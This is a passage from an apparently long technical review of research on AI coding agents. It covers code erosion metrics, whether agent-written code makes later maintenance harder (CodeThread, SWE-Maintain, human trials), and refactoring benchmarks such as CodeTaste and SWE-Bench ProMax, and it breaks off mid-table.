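The difference in level is more convincing than the difference in speed. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, almost the same as famous projects, so the human figures don't depend on large teams or strict review. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has a separate implementation for each family of models, something the metric counts as duplication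 whether or not it was a sensible choice.

A proper control would have programmers write the same 36 programs, one step at a time, without knowing what came next. Until someone does this, the comparison is decent evidence that the agents' code was unusually repetitive and unevenly structured, but poor evidence of how much faster it declined than people's code would have. The gap in verbosity may also be closing. GPT-6 Astra's code on the highest setting had a verbosity of 0.16, lower than the average human repository, although its erosion was still well above the human level.

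### Asking for cleaner code

If agents neglect structure because nobody mentions it, a better prompt should help. Orlanski's team tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt asked for clean, well-grouped code and listed habits to avoid, including oversized functions, needless checks and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor.

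| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% |
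| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 24.0% |

The anti-slop prompt cut average erosion by 34 to 58 percent and verbosity by 28 to 36 percent. The code started out cleaner, but it then generally got worse at about the same rate as without the prompt. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code under the anti-slop prompt was cleaner at the end than at the beginning.

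The prompts also raised costs by about 12 percent and may have made the programs slightly less correct. GPT-5.5 solved 29 steps with the standard prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. Its isolated rate fell much less, so a few extra mistakes in early steps probably caused much of the drop in solved steps. GPT-5.4's isolated rate rose. The results are too mixed to conclude that agents have to give up correctness to write tidier code.

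### Measuring the code while the agent works

A single request at the start of each step may be too vague, or the agent may forget it. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tried more specific requests on 35 of the problems. Whenever an agent changed code, their harness measured the complexity of each changed function, listed any above 6, and asked the agent to bring them under that limit.

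A comparison group of agents received the same general advice after every change but no measurements, to separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of repeated reminders.

| Model | Effect of the reminder on final erosion | Erosion with the reminder | Further effect of complexity reports | Effect of the reports on tests passed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 |
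| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 |

For Haiku, repeating the advice was nearly enough. The other three models needed the numbers, and with the numbers, average erosion never exceeded 0.022 at any step. Agents can therefore avoid the steady decline seen in the earlier runs and hold a structural target across many changes if a tool keeps checking it. The messages made up only about 1 percent of the text the models processed.

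It is less clear how much better the code became. Agents could satisfy the reports by splitting functions, as in the worked example. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained. This calculation is too severe, because it also undoes divisions that a good programmer would want. The researchers looked through 20 of the largest reductions and found that 17 had split the code into named parts that could be tested separately. The same three models' programs also contained 14 to 21 percent fewer branches in total, which splitting alone can't achieve.

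The choice of measurement also matters. Reports on which lines the agent's own tests had missed did not reduce erosion, and they increased it for the same three models.

### Whether erosion predicts failure

The last column of the table matters most for judging the metric. The complexity reports removed nearly all erosion, but the programs passed about as many hidden tests as before. The average difference across the four models was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. If eroded code had been causing many of the failures on this benchmark, removing the erosion should have prevented some of them.

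Adding the reports on missed lines may even have hurt performance slightly. Agents that received both the reports and the reminder passed 1.7 points fewer tests than agents that received only the reminder. The difference is just short of statistical significance, but it is significant under some other reasonable analyses of the same runs.

Chapados and colleagues suggest that high pass rates on SlopCodeBench leave little room for cleaner code to help. This isn't very persuasive, because models given only the reminder passed 67 to 78 percent of the tests at the final step. Their better explanation is that many failures come from misread specifications and missed special cases, which occur in simple functions as well as complicated ones.

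Correlations from the original benchmark runs point the same way:

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with passing the next step | Correlation with the cost of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is almost unrelated to whether the agent passes the next step and only weakly related to cost. Line count predicts both better. Orlanski's team also tried other cut-offs and other ways of weighting length, but none made erosion a good predictor of failure.

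Comparing models is no more helpful. On an earlier set of 20 problems, Orlanski found that GPT-5.4 wrote simpler and less repetitive code than GPT-5.3 Codex but passed fewer tests. On the full set, GPT-5.4's code was still cleaner, and the two models' strict rates were one step apart.

In programs of this size, then, erosion describes how the code is arranged but barely predicts whether the next change will work. It could still matter in larger programs. SlopCodeBench problems end after at most eight steps, and an agent can read a few thousand lines of tangled code without much trouble. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help as programs reach millions of lines, and they propose a new benchmark with long sequences of change requests to test this.

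## Whether agent-written code makes later work harder

SlopCodeBench's metrics barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next step, so untidy code isn't necessarily hard for an agent to extend. A more direct test is to give agents the same later task on human-written and agent-written code, as ChainSWE did. Two other research groups ran this kind of test in 2026, and both found that agents do worse on agent-written code. One group found that agent-written code causes trouble later even if it passes its tests, but the other found no sign that passing code does.

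### How CodeThread swaps the author

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, describe CodeThread, a method for splitting an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. A language model writes a description of what the missing code should do, and an agent writes the functions again from that description.
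3. The researchers keep the agent's version if it passes every pass-to-pass test and fails every fail-to-pass test. As far as the tests can tell, it then does what the developers' version did, and it still has the problem that the original issue describes.
4. The same agent tries to resolve the original issue twice, starting once from the developers' functions and once from its own.

Both runs use the same issue, harness and scoring tests, so a consistent difference between them should come from who wrote the functions.

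The filter in step 3 is strict. Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages, and only 406 yielded a usable version from all four models they tested. The filter also excludes some of the agents' best work, because a task drops out if an agent happens to write the function without the reported bug, which leaves no issue to solve.

### What four models lost

The table shows the percentage of issues that each model resolved, first when starting from the developers' functions and then when starting from its own. FeatBench is a benchmark of new features. The last column and most of the task counts are calculated from the percentages that Patel and colleagues published.

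| Model | SWE-bench Verified (99 tasks) | SWE-bench Multilingual (32 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (259 tasks) | FeatBench (16 tasks) | All 406 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 → 66.7 (−5.1) | 53.1 → 50.0 (−3.1) | 46.3 → 38.6 (−7.7) | 50.0 → 56.2 (+6.2) | 53.2 → 47.0 (−6.2) |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 → 61.6 (−1.0) | 46.9 → 50.0 (+3.1) | 39.0 → 39.8 (+0.8) | 56.2 → 43.8 (−12.5) | 46.1 → 46.1 (0.0) |
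| GLM 4.7 | 65.7 → 62.6 (−3.0) | 62.5 → 59.4 (−3.1) | 45.2 → 32.0 (−13.1) | 62.5 → 56.2 (−6.2) | 52.2 → 42.6 (−9.6) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7 → 68.7 (−6.1) | 65.6 → 62.5 (−3.1) | 43.6 → 36.7 (−6.9) | 56.2 → 56.2 (0.0) | 53.4 → 47.3 (−6.2) |

Two of the columns cover so few tasks that they provide almost no information. A single task is worth 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.2 points on FeatBench. Claude's gain on FeatBench therefore means little, as does GPT-5's 12.5-point loss there, which is a difference of two tasks.

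Three of the four models did clearly worse on their own code than on the developers' code in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which are large enough to take seriously. The exception was GPT-5, which resolved 187 of the 406 tasks whether it started from its own code or the developers'. Patel and colleagues suggest that on some benchmarks GPT-5's score had less room to fall, because it did worse than the others on the developers' code. That can't be the whole explanation, since MiniMax started less than five points higher than GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro and lost 6.9 points.

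Across all four models, the number of resolved issues fell from 832 to 743 out of 1,624, a loss of 5.5 percentage points. The individual results vary more with the choice of tasks. When Patel and colleagues used every task available for each model, not just the shared ones, Claude's loss on SWE-bench Verified shrank to 1.4 points and GLM's loss on SWE-bench Multilingual grew to 13.8 points.

The average loss was about 4 points on bug fixes, 6 on new features and 8 on tasks labelled as refactoring. (These last tasks have fail-to-pass tests, so they aren't strictly refactorings.) GLM accounts for much of this pattern. Without it, the loss on new features is about 3 points, smaller than the loss on bug fixes.

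Patel and colleagues ran each model once per task and starting point, so some of the results were due to luck. In the full data, a model succeeded from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases. That starting point was the developers' code in 64 percent of them, which is too large a share to be luck alone, but it was the agent-written code in the other 36 percent.

### Differences that the tests missed

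To find out what separated the two kinds of case, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several properties shifts the odds of an outcome. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases. The properties included two static metrics of complexity and two of length, each computed after the first and second steps.

None of the static metrics for the first step helped predict when only the developers' code would lead to success. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no effect. Differences between the agent's and developers' versions in input checking or error handling were a better predictor. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the developers' code led to success were 1.83 times as high, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 2.92.

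Here is a simplified example of such a difference:

```
# Developers' version
get_setting(settings, name):
    return settings[name]        # raises an error if the name is missing

# Agent's version
get_setting(settings, name):
    if name is not in settings:
        return ""
    return settings[name]
```

Both versions pass the existing tests if none of them looks up a missing setting. Suppose a later issue requires the program to suggest the right spelling when a user mistypes a setting's name. In the developers' version, an agent can catch the error and add the suggestion, but the same fix would never run in the other version because it raises no error.

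In one of the real cases, a function handled heartbeats, the regular signals a process sends to show that it is still running. The developers' version stored the latest heartbeat, but the agent's version returned without storing it. The agent's later patch left this unchanged, so the program gave an empty date and failed the test.

Two other properties were statistically significant. The developers' code was more often the only successful starting point when the task was easier and when the agent's second patch on its own code was longer than its patch on theirs. The extra length is hard to interpret, because a struggling agent may write more code.

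All of this explains only a small part of the loss. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the developers' code led to success and the agent's functions differed from the developers' in more than style. The second patch left the difference unchanged in 86 percent of these cases, but the difference caused the test failure in only 21 percent. The researchers don't know why most of the others failed.

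Some of the differences may also be due to the descriptions that the agents worked from. Patel and colleagues print one, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy. It requires an error when the inputs don't fit together, but its step-by-step outline of the function doesn't include that check. If the original function also lacked the check, an agent that followed the description would be counted as having changed the input validation.

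### How SWE-Maintain certifies a sequence of changes

Pan and colleagues used complete maintenance tasks instead of rewritten functions. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three real changes in their original order. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Each attempt is a new session, so the agent may build on its earlier code but has no memory of writing it.

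This design let Pan and colleagues look for two problems that an agent may have left behind. One is what they call code debt, which is code that works but is hard to build on. The other is what they call inherited test failures, which are tests from an earlier task that are already failing when the next task begins because the agent's code doesn't work.

To measure the second problem fairly, they had to be sure that the earlier tests ought still to pass. Developers sometimes change their minds. If the first change makes a program print dates in one format and the third switches to another, the first change's tests should fail by the end. Pan and colleagues therefore certified each episode in three stages:

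1. They discarded tasks with unreliable tests or with instructions that gave away the solution.
2. They confirmed that each of the developers' patches made the new tests pass without breaking any that had passed before.
3. They applied the three patches in order and, after each one, reran the tests for that change and all the earlier ones. Everything had to pass, except tests of behaviour that a later patch deliberately redefined.

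The developers' own patches pass all of these tests, so a failure during the evaluation must come from something the agent did or failed to do.

For 108 of the 300 changes, the developers had written no suitable tests, so the researchers wrote some based on the instructions. The instructions are very short, with a median of 24 words, and some may leave out details that the tests require. Any such omissions don't seem to explain the results, which were similar whether or not the instructions came from brief commit titles.

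### What agents lost on their own history

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The tests produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at a second or third change.

All ten combinations solved fewer tasks when they built on their own work. The average loss was 5.6 points (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. Both runs start the first change from identical code, so the gap there indicates how much results vary by chance. On that change, the runs that would later build on their own work scored only 1.8 points higher.

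If success also requires every earlier test to pass, the loss rises to 14.0 points. The next table uses this stricter definition and divides the tasks by the state of the code the agent had left for itself.

| State of the agent's own code before the task | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
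| Already fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes all earlier tests, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

About two-thirds of the tasks began with earlier tests already failing. The 21.9-point loss in this group is partly automatic, since an agent that solves the new task still fails if it leaves an old fault. Nobody had asked the agents to repair old faults, and they couldn't see the tests, so the 1.9 percent success rate doesn't show that they were careless. But the old faults also made new work harder. On the same tasks, agents solved the new task alone 7.6 points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

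In 28 percent of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In 38 percent, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26 percent, the tests ran into missing names or mismatched function inputs. Some of this last group may only mean that an agent chose different names from the developers. Agents still lost 4.4 points on the new task when the only inherited problem was wrong results, so naming differences don't explain the whole loss.

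When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row shows an estimated gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 6.1. That row leaves out 10 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and 18 that the researchers couldn't check.

When agents succeeded, they also did not have to work much harder on their own code. On the 325 tasks they completed from both starting points, they typically used only about 3 percent more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when starting from their own code. OpenHands was the exception and used 19 percent more.

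### One defect reused in the next task

An example from unidiff, a Python library that reads patch files, shows how an old fault can spoil a new task. The first task was to add a helper that reads a patch from a string. The second was to let the library's main class, `PatchSet`, accept a string directly. In simplified form, the alternatives were:

```
# Task 1: add the helper
from_string(text):
    return PatchSet(StringIO(text))       # developers
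    return PatchSet(text.splitlines())    # agent

# Task 2: let PatchSet accept a string
PatchSet(input):
    if input is a string:
        input = StringIO(input)           # agent, starting from the developers' code
        input = input.splitlines()        # same agent, starting from its own code
```

`StringIO` makes a string behave like an open file, so each line keeps the invisible character that marks its end. The agent's helper used `splitlines`, which removes those characters. It failed the tests for the first task, which the agent never saw.

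Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, used `StringIO` and passed the second task when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it copied the earlier `splitlines` solution. The new feature failed for the same reason as the old one, which the agent did not fix.

The agent clearly had the ability to solve the second task, but an example in the codebase misled it. Such examples are usually a sensible guide to a project's conventions.

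### Why the two studies disagree

In CodeThread, Patel and colleagues kept only agent-written code that passed the existing tests, and models still scored 5.5 points lower when working with it. Pan and colleagues found no loss on code that passes. No model appears in both studies, so differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5 lost nothing in CodeThread, so its result alone is consistent with what Pan and colleagues found.

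The disagreement between SWE-Maintain and CodeThread is also a little smaller than it looks. SWE-Maintain's 2.7-point gain is for solving the new task while keeping all the earlier tests passing. For solving the new task alone, SWE-Maintain estimates a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. A modest loss is therefore possible, but not one as large as the average in CodeThread.

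The most likely explanation for the rest is that passing the tests is weaker evidence of correct code in CodeThread than in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread removes the functions that the later patch has to change. When that patch fixes a bug, the existing tests had already missed at least one fault in those functions, so they could easily miss others that an agent introduces. In SWE-Maintain, an agent's earlier change has to pass tests of the behaviour it was supposed to add, so more of the faulty code should end up in the failing group.

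If this is right, part of the loss in CodeThread also comes from code that behaves wrongly in ways the tests hadn't yet caught. The results on input checks and error handling fit this explanation, but problems of these kinds account for only about a fifth of the failures Patel and colleagues examined. One way to test the explanation would be to run both versions of each function on many inputs, as Goel and colleagues did with their probes, and drop every pair in which the two versions behave differently. If the loss remained, code debt would be a much better explanation.

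The later tasks in CodeThread also depend more on the agent's code than those in SWE-Maintain do, since they require changes to the functions it has just written. In SWE-Maintain, 122 of the 200 later changes touch a file that an earlier one also touched, and 55 are unrelated to the earlier changes, so any code debt would have less chance to affect later work.

Project size probably matters too. The median repository in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median reference patch changes 17 lines in one file. An agent can read a project of that size in full and work around an awkward design. CodeThread's largest reliable losses occurred on the later tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to an average of 5 files and 11 functions. We can learn little from SWE-Maintain about projects like those in SWE-bench Pro.

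Pan and colleagues' result is also limited to the third of tasks where the agent-written starting code passed all the earlier tests. These tasks tended to be easier. When starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3 percent of them, against 23.7 percent of the others. The easier tasks do not directly distort the difference between the two starting points, because both were compared on the same tasks, but the result only describes building on work that agents did well.

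The selection is stricter for the third change, because the agent's code counts as passing only if it still passes after the second change. Suppose an agent's first change works, but its awkward design leads to a mistake in the second. When the third task begins, the codebase goes into the group with inherited failures, even though code debt caused the mistake. Pan and colleagues' split could therefore hide some code debt.

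In one reported case, code debt did get past the tests. An agent had to make a scheduling library called parse-crontab work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code added later in the project's history relied on the shared replacement, so 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version. This failure is partly artificial, because the later code was written to fit the developers' version. Anyone adding it to the agent's version would have noticed straight away that `xrange` was missing.

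CodeThread may be biased in the other direction because it uses well-known public benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one of them partly because its tasks had leaked into training data. A model that has memorised the developers' fix can apply it more easily to the developers' functions than to a rewritten version. SWE-Maintain has the same weakness, but Pan and colleagues point out that memorised fixes should also have favoured the developers' code in the passing group, where no such advantage appeared.

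Together, the two studies are good evidence that an agent's earlier mistakes make its later work worse, but weak evidence that its correct code does. Correct code probably has almost no such effect in small Python projects, and its effect in large projects remains unknown.

### Whether static metrics predict trouble

Static metrics were almost no use for predicting later failures in CodeThread, although they should have been of some use if code debt were the main problem. Pan and colleagues also compared the agent's earlier change with the developers' version in the 619 tasks where the agent's earlier code passed its tests. They measured six properties, including the change's length, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None of the six predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'.

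There were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. It did find that unexpected successes, in which the agent succeeded only on its own code, were associated with simpler code and with earlier changes that had already touched the functions the next task needed. The second property was also associated with lower token use, but nobody can measure it in advance because it depends on the next task.

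Results are somewhat better for CodeHealth, a commercial metric from CodeScene. It scores files from 1 to 10 and deducts points for patterns that make code hard for people to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models broke programs significantly less often when they refactored code with high scores. For Claude Code, the difference was not significant. Tidy code may therefore matter less to stronger agents, but the paper also describes Claude Code as conservative, so it may have broken less code because it attempted fewer changes.

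A metric could still predict how much work the code takes, even if it can't predict failure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) tests this on 465 pull requests written by agents. The main analysis adjusts for the number of changed lines, but only an exploratory analysis adjusts for the size of the files the reviewing agents had to read. File size is an obvious rival explanation, since on SlopCodeBench line count predicted the cost of the next step better than erosion did. The paper also cites earlier work on the Maintainability Index, whose correlation with resolving issues varied between models.

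For now, a team that wants to know whether an agent can safely build on some code will learn more from running a thorough set of old tests than from any of these scores.

### When people take over the code

Neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain includes human maintainers. Patel and colleagues considered including them but would have had to recruit a large number of developers. Their absence is a serious gap because people still do most of the maintenance in at least some projects. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made 83 percent of 1,543 later commits to files that agents had created.

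Pan and colleagues advise practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping old tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Their evidence supports this only where agents will do the later work, since a person may struggle with code that an agent reads easily.

The closest thing to a direct test is a randomised trial from late 2024, reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Developers first added a feature to a small Java web application, about half of them using AI assistants. The researchers then randomly gave 75 new developers, most of them professionals, either AI-assisted or unassisted code and had them extend the feature without AI.

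| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code (40 people) | Unassisted code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth at the end | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage at the end | 70% | 70% |
| Average rating of own productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the trial can't rule out a slowdown of about a fifth. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one.

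The times are also unreliable. Nearly half of the participants across the two phases didn't finish in one sitting, and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. In the first phase, only developers who liked AI assistants used them, so the two sets of code came from different kinds of developers. The analysis adjusted for Java skill, but it couldn't remove every difference.

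People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for unassisted code. But they also removed complex functions more often, in 20 percent of cases compared with 9 percent, and the overall quality scores were almost equal.

The code handed on in the trial had all met the acceptance tests, much like the passing group in SWE-Maintain, and neither study found a disadvantage. But the assistants were mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and Borg and colleagues saw no case in which someone handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The application was also small, with about 2,500 lines before anyone changed it. The trial is modest evidence that AI assistance in 2024 didn't make code much harder for the next person to work on, but it provides little evidence about code that agents write almost entirely by themselves.

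The study also did not measure the effect of remembering one's own code, because everyone in the second phase was new to the project. In practice, the person who makes the next change is often the one who made the last. Someone who wrote the code by hand may remember it better than someone who asked an agent for it, which could make the next change easier even if the code is no better.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether agent-written code makes later work harder. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other group used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so its students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their code, then extended it with only the chatbot to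 help.

The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. They did only slightly better than the others on the extension, and worse once the researchers adjusted for how well each student's first version worked. That adjustment removes part of the agent's benefit, because the agent helped students get a working first version. The agent probably gave students a better starting point, but their weaker understanding offset most of that advantage. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily help people remember code they hadn't written.

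*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 35 participants, including professional developers, students and academic staff. Each participant worked both with code they had written themselves and with code they had generated by prompting. With the code they had written, participants solved a comprehension task 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more of the small changes that the researchers had planted. Comprehension was significantly lower among participants who relied heavily on the chat and put little effort into the task, so the loss of comprehension may depend a good deal on how people use these tools.

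## Restructuring code without changing what it does

Developers usually refactor code when it becomes hard to work with. The standard benchmarks mostly leave refactoring out, because an empty patch, or one that makes the structure worse, can pass the same behavioural tests as a good refactoring. Upgrades and migrations pose a similar problem, though evaluators can at least test whether the code works in the new environment.

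Refactoring benchmarks need to check the structure of the code. Some search the code for patterns, some test a new interface, and others have a language model compare the patch with written criteria. Any of these checks can reject a good refactoring or accept an unfinished one.

### How CodeTaste scores a refactoring

Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, collected 100 large refactorings from 87 open-source projects in six programming languages. In the average task, the developers had changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines. To check whether an agent has made the same improvement, the benchmark uses search rules, which the researchers built in four steps:

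1. A language model described the refactoring, using the developers' patch and the discussion around it.
2. An agent read the description and the old code, then proposed rules for code that should disappear and code that should appear. It couldn't see the developers' new version.
3. A program tried each rule on both versions. It kept a rule for unwanted code only if the rule matched something in the old version and nothing in the new one. For wanted code, it required the reverse.
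4. Another model removed rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class.

The average task has 63 rules for unwanted code and 18 for wanted code. The agent's patch must also preserve behaviour. To allow for unreliable tests, the researchers ran the test suite five times on the old code and five times on the developers' version. The agent's code has to do at least as well as the worst of these runs.

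> alignment score = rules satisfied ÷ all rules, if the patch preserves behaviour, and 0 otherwise

Unchanged code scores 0 because it satisfies none of the rules.

One task comes from the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud services. Its tests used an outside package called `mock`, which creates stand-ins for parts of a program. Python now includes its own version, so the developers switched to that and had the test files import it from a shared place in the project:

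```
import mock                  # old code
from tests import mock       # developers' version, through the project
from unittest import mock    # Claude Sonnet 4.5's version, straight from Python
```

GPT-5.2 left the old line in all 178 test files and added a small file that redirected it to Python's version. This can work without any of the developers' clean-up, and GPT-5.2 satisfied only 3.1 percent of the rules. But Sonnet 4.5, which updated 144 of the files, satisfied only 15.6 percent, partly because it didn't follow the project's way of importing `mock`. Thillen and colleagues admit this is a bit harsh.

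Other rules may also be too strict. A human expert checked a sample of 30 rules for wanted code. The filter in step 4 had kept 19 of them, and the expert thought that 5 of those 19 enforced an arbitrary choice. The rules can also be too lenient, because one match is enough to satisfy a rule for wanted code. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every rule after changing 43 files, although the developers had changed 51. How thoroughly behaviour is checked also varies between projects, because a project could qualify with as few as ten tests, and only 30 percent of its tests had to pass.

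### Agents with and without instructions

CodeTaste gives agents each task in two forms. The Instructed Track describes the refactoring in about 1,900 characters. The Open Track names only an area to improve, in about 38 characters, and the agent has to work out what to change. The table shows Thillen and colleagues' alignment scores. For the last column, the agent wrote several plans, and a judge with access to the developers' solution chose the plan closest to it.

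| Model | Instructed | Open | Open, with a plan first | Open, with the closest of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

When given instructions, the stronger models differed mainly in how often they broke something. GPT-5.2 satisfied 89 percent of the rules and preserved behaviour in 76 percent of tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 percent and preserved behaviour in 43 percent. Sonnet often ran search-and-replace commands across many files, whereas GPT-5.2 made separate edits. In a task from Mockito, a Java testing library, Sonnet satisfied 99 percent of the rules but left code that wouldn't build. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet did, so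 more testing doesn't explain its advantage.

The Open Track scores are harder to interpret. In the Mockito task, the developers had split one large package into five and renamed several central classes. The agents were told only to "Improve internal organization and naming", and both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected typos in class names. They seem to have missed the larger problem. But in a task from Bytebase, a database tool, the instruction was "Refactor routing system". The developers had tidied the names of routes in the web interface, while Sonnet reorganised the routing on the server, so it scored zero regardless of the quality of its work.

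Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring agreement with the original developers misses some valid refactorings. They also don't know what score another human developer could realistically get. The Open Track is therefore good evidence that agents rarely choose the same refactoring as the developers, but weaker evidence that agents choose badly.

Patch sizes suggest that agents were too cautious. GPT-5.2 changed about 2,000 lines per task with full instructions, almost exactly as many as the developers, but only about 630 on the Open Track. FixedBench had found agents too ready to edit working code, so agents are not consistently too cautious or too eager. When GPT-5.2 wrote a plan first, its patches grew to about 1,670 lines and its score nearly doubled, without breaking more behaviour. Other models gained less from planning, and MiniMax's score fell.

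### How SWE-Bench ProMax selects its tasks

In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) rely on tests alone, but they chose and rewrote the tasks to make the test results more meaningful. They wanted to avoid several weaknesses of earlier benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, 86 percent of the tasks change a single file, and the best agents already resolved more than 75 percent of all tasks. The audit that led OpenAI to drop that benchmark also found flaws in nearly 60 percent of its unsolved tasks, including overly strict tests in 35.5 percent and tests of unstated requirements in 18.8 percent. Earlier refactoring benchmarks each covered only one language, and no human had reviewed the tests in the largest, which had 1,099 Java tasks.

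The researchers started with 29,782 changes that developers had made since January 2025 and described with the word "refactor". They rebuilt the software environment for each one and discarded any change where the developers' own code failed the tests. Experts then removed small or simple tasks, deleted unfair tests and wrote new descriptions. This left 170 tasks from 70 projects in seven languages. The average reference patch changes 11.5 source files and 262 lines.

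One task comes from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. So many files depended on one configuration file that changing one value meant rebuilding nearly the whole framework. The developers split up the configuration file and updated 244 files to match. The framework should behave exactly as before, but rebuilding it after changing a setting should take much less time.

In the final review, experts checked that the tests pass if and only if the agent has done the refactoring correctly. The old code must therefore fail them, so ProMax, like SWE-bench, leaves out refactorings that no test can detect, such as tidying the inside of a function.

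Many of ProMax's tasks also change what the program does. When Shi and colleagues had a language model label the tasks, it labelled only 66.5 percent as refactoring clean-up, and it found new features in 43.5 percent and bug fixes in 41.2 percent. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool schedule work by the hour instead of by the day, which is a new feature. Refactoring in ProMax therefore covers more than pure restructuring, as it does in CodeThread, where agents had their largest average losses on refactoring tasks. ProMax tests large structural changes, but its scores don't isolate how well agents preserve behaviour.

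### Scores on SWE-Bench ProMax

Shi and colleagues ran six models in two harnesses, a minimal one and OpenHands, which has more tools.

| Model | Resolved, minimal harness | Resolved, OpenHands | Cost per task, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% | $3.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% | $4.77 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% | $0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% | $0.72 |
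| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% | $1.49 |

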